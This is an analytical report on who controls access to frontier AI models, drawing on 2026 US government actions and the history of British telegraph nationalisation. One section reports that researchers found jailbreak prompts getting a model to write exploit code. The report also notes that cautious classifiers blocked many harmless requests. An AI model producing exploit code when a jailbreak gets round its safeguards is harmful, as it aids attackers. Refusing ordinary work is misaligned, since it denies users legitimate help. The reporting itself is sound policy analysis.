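# Will Access to Frontier AI Be Enclosed, Public or in an Unstable Middle? A Forecast from the History of Information Infrastructure

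## What do "enclosed", "public" and "unstable middle" mean for AI access?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program, answer questions in most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few private companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and since 2026 governments have also been deciding who may use them. It is unsettled who will be able to use the strongest models in future, and who will be able to deny others access. Earlier generations had the same argument over telegraph lines, telephone exchanges, satellite photographs and company records, control of which often passed between private owners and public bodies.

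A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Training is the expensive part. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, when spending on frontier training was roughly tripling every year. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and, with some further training, alter it.

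Most people reach the strongest models through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the owner's servers and users send requests over the internet that the owner can filter, log or refuse. Under vetted access, the owner or a government approves each user beforehand. A developer can instead make a model open-weight by publishing its weights for anyone to download, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

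An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open source model in its glossary as one whose weights and other essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, are released on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

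### Ownership, use and control

Who owns a model, who may use it, and who can change or stop it are separate questions, though arguments about access often merge them. If a defence ministry trains a powerful model and keeps it secret, the public owns the model through the state, but almost nobody in the public can use it. When a private telephone company has a legal duty to serve, its shareholders own the network, but any household in its area can have a line at the published rate and can complain to a regulator if the company refuses.

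Laws commonly impose duties of this kind in other industries. Korinek and Vipra point to the US Federal Power Act, which forbids undue preference between customers and unreasonable differences in rates and service, and to an EU directive that lets national regulators impose access requirements on communications networks. They suggest that similar rules could suit AI, because people without access to AI services might be at a great economic disadvantage.

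| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who may use it | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model of a defence ministry | The state | Officials whom the ministry clears | The ministry |
| Telephone company with a duty to serve | Private shareholders | Anyone in its area who pays the set rate | The company, within limits that a regulator enforces |
| Chatbot on general sale | A private company | Anyone, until the company changes its terms | The company |
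| Published weights | The developer, who sets the licence | Anyone with suitable hardware or a host | Each holder can change their own copy; nobody can stop every copy |

The last column is hard to fill in because changing a model and stopping it are different powers. The owner of a hosted model can do both overnight, for every customer at once. Once the weights are published, anyone can change the model, but no one can switch it off for everyone.

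### A test for the three outcomes

A forecast needs terms such as "enclosed" and "public" to be defined so that two people looking at the same facts would apply them in the same way. The test used here is a convention, and it applies to one country on one date. The frontier is set by the strongest model that any developer or government has disclosed, whether or not outsiders can use it. Another model counts as near the frontier if the best models passed its level of performance no more than six months earlier.

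Access is enclosed if most adults in the country have no near-frontier model that they can use without individual approval and at a price an ordinary household could afford. This applies whether a company or a state restricts access.

Access is public if most adults can use such a model and at least one of these supports holds that use in place:

- a public body supplies the model under a legal mandate;
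- a private supplier has to serve all comers, and a customer whom it refuses can go to a court or regulator;
- at least two publishers, answerable to different governments, have released near-frontier weights that other companies may lawfully host for the public.

The condition about two publishers is needed because published weights stay public permanently but become outdated. If a country relies on one publisher and that publisher stops, its newest open model drops out of the near-frontier group within six months.

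Every other case is a middle, in which most people can use a near-frontier model, but only because a supplier or a government currently allows it. A chatbot on general sale belongs here, however many customers it has. A country with several competing chatbots would too, because competition makes refusal less likely but doesn't give anyone a right to be served.

Doubling the six-month allowance would move some cases from the unstable middle into the public class. The test will also tend to make access look more public than it is, because nobody can measure a lag behind a model that its owner has never disclosed.

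### What makes a middle unstable

A middle is unstable when the way it works creates pressure to leave it. The best-known example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin in 1968, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents it as the starting point for thinking about shared resources. Any herder may graze animals on a pasture. Each gains the full value of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails, even without an outside shock.

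Using a model does not wear it out, but selling access to it can still undermine the terms of sale. If a company sells access to anyone, its rivals can train their own models on its model's answers, a technique called distillation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists Alpaca among the open models trained on a closed model's outputs. Distillation gives the company a reason to restrict its sales. The customers it shuts out then have a reason to demand rules or back a rival that publishes its weights, and the terms of access shift again.

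Mixed arrangements can also last. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures that their users had governed for generations, some for centuries, without private owners or a central regulator in charge. In Garrido-Merchán's summary of her findings, people affected by the rules can help change them, monitors answer to the users, penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence, and disputes are heard quickly and cheaply. Pressure builds up in these places too, but members can adjust the rules without abandoning the arrangement.

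For frontier AI, a middle counts as unstable if the terms of access for whole classes of users have changed at least twice in the past two years, each time because the arrangement itself led to copying, misuse, losses, or complaints from those left out. A change caused only by a war or an election does not count. For a telegraph network, whose equipment lasted for decades, twenty years would be a fairer window. A mixture that does not meet this standard is a settled mix and belongs to none of the three outcomes.

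### Excludability, rivalry and natural monopoly

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who have not paid, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is both. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is very hard to keep people from catching them. Model weights are non-rival, since a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. They are excludable only as long as the owner keeps the file secret. Hosted access is excludable too, and somewhat rival, because every request uses chip time that could serve someone else.

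Korinek and Vipra conclude from non-rivalry that once a model exists, the best price for society is zero. But a price of zero does not pay for training, and the cost of training pulls the market towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion a year to develop, plus $10 a year for each user, and that 50 million people want it. A single supplier's development cost is $20 per user, so it breaks even at a price of $30. If two suppliers each develop a model and split the market evenly, each has 25 million users and a development cost of $40 per user, so it must charge $50 to break even.

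A newcomer that matches an established supplier's price of $40 earns $30 per user above running costs, so it needs about 33 million users, two thirds of the market, to cover its $1 billion. If the established supplier cuts its price to $30, the newcomer needs all 50 million. An investor who works this out stays away, and the established supplier can then charge far more than $30. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that a single producer would avoid duplicate training costs but would gain substantial market power. They proposed regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal rights of access, which is how a private monopoly can end up in the public class.

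A larger market shrinks the advantage of a single supplier. With 500 million users and the same $1 billion development cost, one supplier needs $12 from each user and each of two suppliers needs $14, a gap that few customers would notice. If the development cost also grows tenfold, the figures return to $30 and $50. The pull towards monopoly therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that nobody could yet tell.

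The record since then has favoured competition. In 2023 they had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead; by November 2024 they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. The same brief still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, and it lists selective access to the most capable models among the ways large incumbents could shut out smaller rivals. Having eight suppliers makes enclosure by a single company unlikely, but all eight could still restrict access at once, for instance on a government's instruction.

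### Publicness by degrees, and openness that misleads

Other writers draw the lines differently. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, place AI projects on a "gradient of publicness". They look at a project's public attributes (can people get at it?), its public functions (does it serve public goals?) and public control over it (does the public govern, fund or produce it?). Their six levels, from least to most public, run as follows:

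1. Commercial components that anyone can use, such as PyTorch, a programming toolkit that Meta released.
2. Commercial infrastructure with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.
3. Public computing, such as the EU's AI Factories.
4. Publicly provided components, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings.
5. A complete public system on commercial computers, such as OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's machines.
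6. A complete public system throughout, such as Alia, a language model that the publicly run Barcelona Supercomputing Center built on its own supercomputer.

Sieker and colleagues agree that public infrastructure need not belong to the state, but their gradient grades individual projects, while the three outcomes here describe what a whole population can use. Alia ranks at the top of the gradient regardless of its capability, so a country with a model like Alia could still have enclosed access to the frontier. The white paper also calls for at least one fully open source model with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems. Sieker and colleagues rate the publicness of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek as limited because the developers of these open-weight models disclose too little about their training data. Under the test above, however, an open-weight model near the frontier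 counts towards public access, since people can run it without seeing the data.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that much of the AI that companies call open is closed in practice. People who download a model may learn little about how the developer made it, and a few large companies still hold the computing power, data and development tools that a serious competitor would need. Critics call the misleading use of the label "openwashing".

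In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and had trained annotators examine each week's most popular models. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed available training data. By 2025 the share was 39%. Part of that fall probably reflects a change in what people download, because the popular early models were small text and image classifiers that mattered far less commercially. Even so, a user who picks an open model today is much less likely to be able to find out what data it was trained on.

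Whether that matters depends on what the user wants. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members complained that many "open" releases leave out data and code. But they thought the weights were what they needed, and that the data and code would be of little practical use to them because almost none of them could afford to retrain a large model.

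Both sides are right, one about use and the other about control. Weights are enough for use, provided that somebody can run the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that an open-weight model that needs a great deal of computing power may be out of reach even for many researchers, which is why the test above requires that other companies may lawfully host the model. Meta's licence for Llama passes, since it shuts out only companies with 700 million or more monthly users. Weights alone fall well short of giving outsiders control. Outsiders can probe and modify the model, but they cannot check what the developer trained it on or reproduce the result. Widder and colleagues are also right about dependence, because people who can download this year's model have no say over whether anyone publishes next year's.

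### Why use history

The market for frontier AI is only a few years old, and none of its access arrangements has run its full course. For older information infrastructure, we can see the whole history, including who paid for the first network, who was left out, and what finally made a government or an owner change the terms. Much of it also had the cost structure of the worked example, in which the first unit is expensive and additional users are cheap to serve. But a handful of cases cannot supply reliable odds, and the similarity can mislead. Korinek and Vipra warn competition authorities, who feel they acted too late against the big internet platforms, about "fighting the previous war". For example, network effects made those platforms hard to leave because each user gained from the presence of the others, whereas a chatbot user gains little from a stranger's use of it. A historical case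 is therefore evidence about AI only as far as the conditions that drove it also hold for AI, and each condition must be checked separately.

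## Who can use the strongest models today, and who decides?

Most of the current arrangement for access to the strongest models dates from April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a model it did not intend to sell to the public.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model for a few weeks to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

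The same skill helps people repair software and break into it, so Anthropic gave the model only to defenders. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they sent and $125 for each million the model returned. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, and reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

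Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but it made this decision itself. A hospital or software firm outside the list could not buy access, and no law entitled it to any.

### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic enlarged the programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

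The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joined could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might get the model well before it went on general sale.

Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. He did not ban licensing, though, and agencies kept whatever powers they already held under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so it gave customers no new claim to a model.

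### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the reply. Anthropic set them cautiously, so they also blocked many harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

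On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide but kept selling its other models.

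Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if every company faced the same standard. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute.

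Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells Claude through its cloud service. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that every weaker model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown kept very little out of attackers' hands.

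Anthropic and the government then spent about two weeks working out how the models could return. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it reports blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised four things:

- early government access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
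- quick warning to officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these as commitments, partly continuing work it already did with the government, so it is hard to tell how far they were a condition of getting the models back. Lutnick described the outcome as an approval, writing on X that his side had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

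The two models came back on different terms. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed unavailable until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. It returned to users worldwide the next day, with blocked requests rerouted to the older Claude Opus 4.8. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so Washington had a say over who could use the model that did not depend on the directive.

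### The legal basis and the doubts about it

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

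Egan wrote *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* for Just Security before the letter was public, and correctly guessed the statute it relied on. He noted that Commerce often sends private "is informed" letters like this one, usually to stop chip companies selling to particular buyers linked to weapons programmes. He found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national anywhere. He also could not see why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, but mentioned speculation that it was because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

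The letter did not settle his doubt about how broadly the military intelligence rule had been applied. The rule concerns users from a short list of countries, but Lutnick had also applied it to Canadians and Germans.

A more basic difficulty is whether anything was exported at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A Fable user sees only the answers, never the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the export rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

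Commerce's best reply is probably that a company selling a model's answers to a rival may be gradually transferring the technology, because the rival can train its own model on those answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on release inside the United States exclude that version. The analogy is fair, but distillation has become so common that a court might not find it decisive.

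Other lawyers were less sceptical. In Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, in contrast to the supply chain label. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

The doubters have the stronger reading of the rules, at least for people who only use a model through a website. But the legal weakness made little difference at the time, because an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on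 23 June. The controls ended a week later.

The controls also reach only hosted models. Tech Policy Press observes that a hosted model's weights stay on American servers while access crosses the border, and that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are released. A developer that wanted to avoid such letters would therefore have a reason to publish its weights, though it would lose most of its revenue from the model.

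### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy staff asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

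OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, it announced that the model would go first to a few trusted partners, whose "participation has been shared with the government". That wording doesn't make clear who chose the partners. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The first group had 20 partners.

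OpenAI wrote that a government process like this should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and defenders who need them. It agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. The Fable 5 shutdown two weeks earlier probably made the voluntary request harder to refuse.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, according to a source cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), the administration gave the company the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the June order and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. OpenAI made the model generally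 available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it did. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 only a week before the White House denied that approvals existed. The distinction made no practical difference to a customer who wanted the model in late June.

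### Release terms and government powers since July

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework, which was due early that month. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. The White House still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers outside the talks could not look up what would trigger a review, and customers could not tell whether a delay came from the company or the government.

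The main public agreement of the autumn, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", centres on independent audits and internal controls and has little to do with access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in late September after a meeting with Trump, who called it "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

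In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the Treasury Secretary as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the Force was setting deadlines for developers, including 31 December for hiring external safety auditors. The White House now had a standing body to deal with the companies, but Congress had still not passed a law on who could hold back a model, for how long, or on what evidence.

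In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In early December, members of Congress proposed two stronger bills, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them with a third already under discussion. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

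The bills would change current practice by different amounts. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues regard as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills deal with stopping releases, so they would probably not help a customer whom a company turned away. They could give government review a much firmer legal basis while leaving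 access as easy to revoke as before.

Anthropic has made vetting a permanent part of how it sells its models. On 6 October it replaced the invitation-based Glasswing scheme with a larger Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. Approved users get models with fewer blocks on security work. The programme covers Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic intends it to cover new models as well. About 50 organisations had access in April and about 200 in June. Any security team can now apply, though Anthropic still decides which ones qualify.

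### An unstable middle, with two qualifications

Access to frontier AI in the United States does not meet the definition of enclosed as of December 2026. Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, when both were at or near the frontier. Any model that has overtaken them did so within the past six months, which is within the test's limit. Even the June shutdown would not have counted as enclosure, because Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available and Mythos Preview was only two months old.

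Neither of the first two supports makes access public. No public body supplies a near-frontier model under a mandate, and no customer can demand service through a regulator. When Fable 5 disappeared, the customer that went to court sued the government for stopping the sale, because Anthropic had no duty to sell. The remaining support, near-frontier open weights from publishers under two different governments, depends on the open-weight lag. A short lag would move the United States into the public class, and the call is close enough to need separate examination.

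If the open-weight models fall short of the strongest models, access today is somewhere between enclosed and public. Whether that middle position is unstable depends on how many of the changes in 2026 came from the arrangement itself.

| Change in access | Who made it | Cause | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: only selected organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Misuse that Anthropic expected | Doubtful, since nobody had yet misused the model |
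| 12 June: Fable 5 goes off for everyone | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Report that prompts could bypass the safeguards | Yes |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 goes to 20 partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security concerns before launch | Doubtful, for the same reason as April |
| October: security teams can apply for fewer blocks | Anthropic | Safeguards that obstructed legitimate security work | Probably |

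The standard for calling the arrangement unstable is two changes in two years. A generous count gives four and a strict count gives two, though each change in the strict count is open to challenge. If the June directive was a political move against Anthropic, it counts as an outside shock and the strict count falls to one. The stronger reason for calling the arrangement unstable is that all four changes come from the same problem. A company that sells a capable model to everyone also sells it to attackers, and the safeguards that keep attackers out annoy honest customers and sometimes fail. Every new model with better hacking skills will raise that problem again.

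In July, members of the public using Fable 5 for writing, study or ordinary programming had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 partners. But the best models for finding and exploiting software flaws required approval, so access was enclosed for security researchers without it.

Most people outside the United States could buy the same general models as Americans in December, so their countries usually fall into the same class. But in June a foreign official had cut them off overnight on an untested legal theory, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

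## Why did Britain nationalise the telegraph and telephone while the United States kept them private?

Britain and the United States had much the same telegraph equipment, and until 1870 private companies sold telegrams in both countries. The British state then bought the companies, and it later took over the telephone as well. American politicians debated nationalisation for some seventy years, but the federal government controlled the telegraph and telephone lines for only twelve months, at the end of the First World War, before returning them to their owners. Since the technology was so similar, the explanation has to lie in law, politics or money.

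### The campaign against the British companies

Much of the detail about the British purchase comes from Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907). Meyer, a former University of Chicago economist, opposed public ownership, but he worked from parliamentary papers and printed some figures that hurt his case. He gave large sums in dollars, which convert at five to the pound.

Three companies carried most British telegrams in the early 1860s, and prices were falling. The largest, the Electric and International, took in about ten shillings per message in 1851 and two in 1865. In 1861 a newcomer, the United Kingdom Telegraph Company, began charging a flat shilling for twenty words over any distance, and the two older companies matched it wherever they competed. None of them could make a profit at that rate on long routes. In 1865 they dropped it together, and messages going more than 200 miles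 then cost two shillings.

Merchants had used the cheap rate for four years when the main telegraph companies agreed to end it. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been asking for state purchase since 1856 and now pressed harder. Newspapers, which bought news by telegraph, joined them. *The Economist* wrote of the telegraph companies in April 1868 that probably no other interest in the kingdom was "so cordially disliked by the press".

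In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, whether the Post Office should run the telegraph. Scudamore reported in 1866 that it should. Of the 2,950 places he looked at where the post office was busy enough to issue money orders, 1,413 had no telegraph. The telegraph companies followed the railways and put their offices where business was best. He also compared Britain with Belgium and Switzerland, whose governments ran cheap telegraphs. Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters, while Britons sent one for every 121.

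That comparison was weak because, as Meyer pointed out, Britons wrote 25 letters a head each year and Belgians only five. Measured against population, the gap was modest, with one telegram for every 5.3 Britons and one for every 4.25 Belgians. Belgium also lost money on every domestic telegram and made up the loss on foreign ones.

In another table, Scudamore rated the telegraph service in 486 English and Welsh towns and found 30% of them well served. The New Statesman (2019) reports that about 70% of the population had poor service or none, a figure that probably comes from this table. But he called more than half of the other towns "indifferently" served, and in those the telegraph office was outside the town limits but within half a mile of the post office.

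Parliament hardly tested any of this. Both main parties had committed to buying the telegraphs, and the government wanted to pass the bill before the 1868 election. About 25 or 30 interests had petitioned against it, but Scudamore admitted to the committee examining the bill that the government had since reached agreements with all but one, so few people were left to question his numbers.

As an alternative, the companies had offered to merge, let Parliament cap their prices, and raise dividends above a set limit only if they also cut charges. British gas companies already worked under similar rules. Parliament rejected the offer, although American governments accepted something close to it from the telephone company AT&T about forty years later.

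### What Britain paid and what it got

The preamble to *The Telegraph Act, 1868* promised a "cheaper, more widely extended, and more expeditious System of Telegraphy". A second Act in 1869 provided the money, and the Post Office took over the telegraphs on 5 February 1870.

| Item | Official estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buying out the companies and the railways' rights | £6 million at most (July 1868) | About £8 million |
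| Rearranging and extending the lines | £200,000, then £300,000 | £1.7 million |
| Telegrams in the first year | 11.65 million | 9.85 million in 1870–71 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51% to 56% | 92.5% on average up to 1901 |

The state paid the telegraph companies twenty times their net profit for the year to June 1868. Scudamore defended the price by arguing that profits were growing by 10% a year, so waiting a year would cost another £500,000. But the companies had almost stopped building new lines when talk of nationalisation began, and had also cut maintenance, which raised their profits. The state's early announcement of its interest therefore increased the price it paid.

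The railway leases were a worse surprise for the government. Most telegraph poles stood on railway land under leases that had about 24 years left on average, and when the leases ended the railways could have started their own telegraph businesses. The government had to buy out that right too. In 1869 ministers told the Commons, according to Hansard, that £700,000 would be "amply sufficient". Meyer infers that the final cost was between £2 million and £2.2 million. Scudamore had not known the terms of the leases when the Commons gave the bill its second reading.

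The results were good for users. Sending twenty words anywhere in the country now cost a shilling. The Post Office examined 7,000 messages sent from large cities in 1872 and found an average charge of just over a shilling, about half what the companies would have charged in 1865. London had 95 telegraph offices in 1869 and 334 at the end of 1870. Traffic rose from about 6.5 million messages in 1869 to 19 million in 1874–75 and 26.5 million in 1879–80.

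The flat rate also hurt some customers. An 1869 article in Dickens Journals Online pointed out that a one-shilling minimum would double the price of sixpenny messages within a town. Traffic grew by about 14% a year in the first decade of state ownership, slightly slower than the 16% a year under the private companies between 1855 and 1866, though they had started from a much smaller base.

Over the next 35 years, net revenue covered the interest on the purchase debt only in 1870–71 and from 1879–80 to 1883–84. The House of Commons then overrode ministers and cut the minimum price to sixpence for twelve words. It also raised telegraphists' wages repeatedly, partly because telegraphists voted. Nearly 450 of the 670 MPs elected in 1906 had promised to support an inquiry into Post Office pay. By then the unpaid interest came to about £4.5 million.

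Meyer treats this as proof that the state should not have bought the telegraph. It can also be read as Parliament choosing to subsidise telegrams, and the subsidy was not enormous. In 1900–01 the operating loss and interest together came to about £530,000 on roughly 90 million telegrams, or about a penny-halfpenny each. The economist Stanley Jevons, who had supported nationalisation, came to think such subsidies were paying for trivial messages: "Men have been known to telegraph for a clean pocket handkerchief". Scudamore would have minded less, since he had complained in the 1860s that people didn't use the telegraph to tell their families they would miss dinner.

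### How the telephone fell under the telegraph law

In 1868 Scudamore and the government had told Parliament that the Post Office did not need a monopoly. A year later, facing a much larger bill, they asked for one. The Post Office was about to run many unprofitable country lines, and without a monopoly a new company could have taken the profitable traffic between the big cities. Parliament agreed, seven years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone.

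In 1880 the Post Office's lawyers persuaded a court that a telephone was a kind of telegraph. From then on, private companies could run telephones only under licence from the Post Office, as Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That* explains. The US Commerce Department made a similar move in June 2026 when it applied export law to a chatbot, but the British ruling came from a court and governed the industry for decades.

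The companies paid royalties for their fixed-term licences. Meyer puts the royalties at about £1.7 million between 1892 and 1906, so the telegraph department earned money from a service that took some of its customers.

The government then took over the network in two steps. In March 1892 the Postmaster General told the Commons that he would buy the trunk lines, the long-distance wires between towns, from the National Telephone Company and confine it to local service. *A History of the British Post Office* connects this change of policy to complaints about the company's service. After the sale, the company's local networks could reach one another only through the Post Office. At the end of 1911 the company's licence ran out and the Post Office took over the rest of the network, so some historians date the takeover to 1911 and others to 1912. The *New Statesman* notes that the Liberal government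 had Conservative support for the takeover.

Taking over the telephone was easier than buying the telegraph. Ministers did not need to persuade Parliament to abolish a private industry, because the telephone industry had never had an independent right to exist. The licence had also settled the date of the decision decades in advance. The company was in a weak position to bargain over price, since it had no future profits to sell once its licence ended. The telegraph companies' leases on railway land had also been due to expire, but those rights would have passed to the railways, and the state had to pay a large sum as a result.

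A fixed end date probably also discourages investment, because a company that expects to lose its network in a few years has little reason to improve it. Historians disagree about how far Post Office policy held back the British telephone. The older view is that official restrictions were to blame, while some recent research gives more weight to how people at the time wanted to use telephones.

The Post Office ran the telephone system until 1981, when the government split it off as British Telecom. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government sold just over half of the company to private investors. Ministers wanted the company to modernise the network without adding to government borrowing. Public finance had troubled the state telegraph almost from the start, and it also helped to end state ownership of the telephone.

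### Why Congress never bought the telegraph

The American telegraph began as a federal project. Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build a line between Washington and Baltimore, which carried its first official message on 24 May 1844, and the Post Office briefly ran it. Morse offered to sell the government his patent for $100,000. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) quotes the senator and presidential candidate Henry Clay, who warned that private owners would be able to "monopolize intelligence". The Postmaster General recommended government ownership in 1845 and again in 1846. Congress declined, and private companies built the network. By 1866 one of them, Western Union, had absorbed its main rivals.

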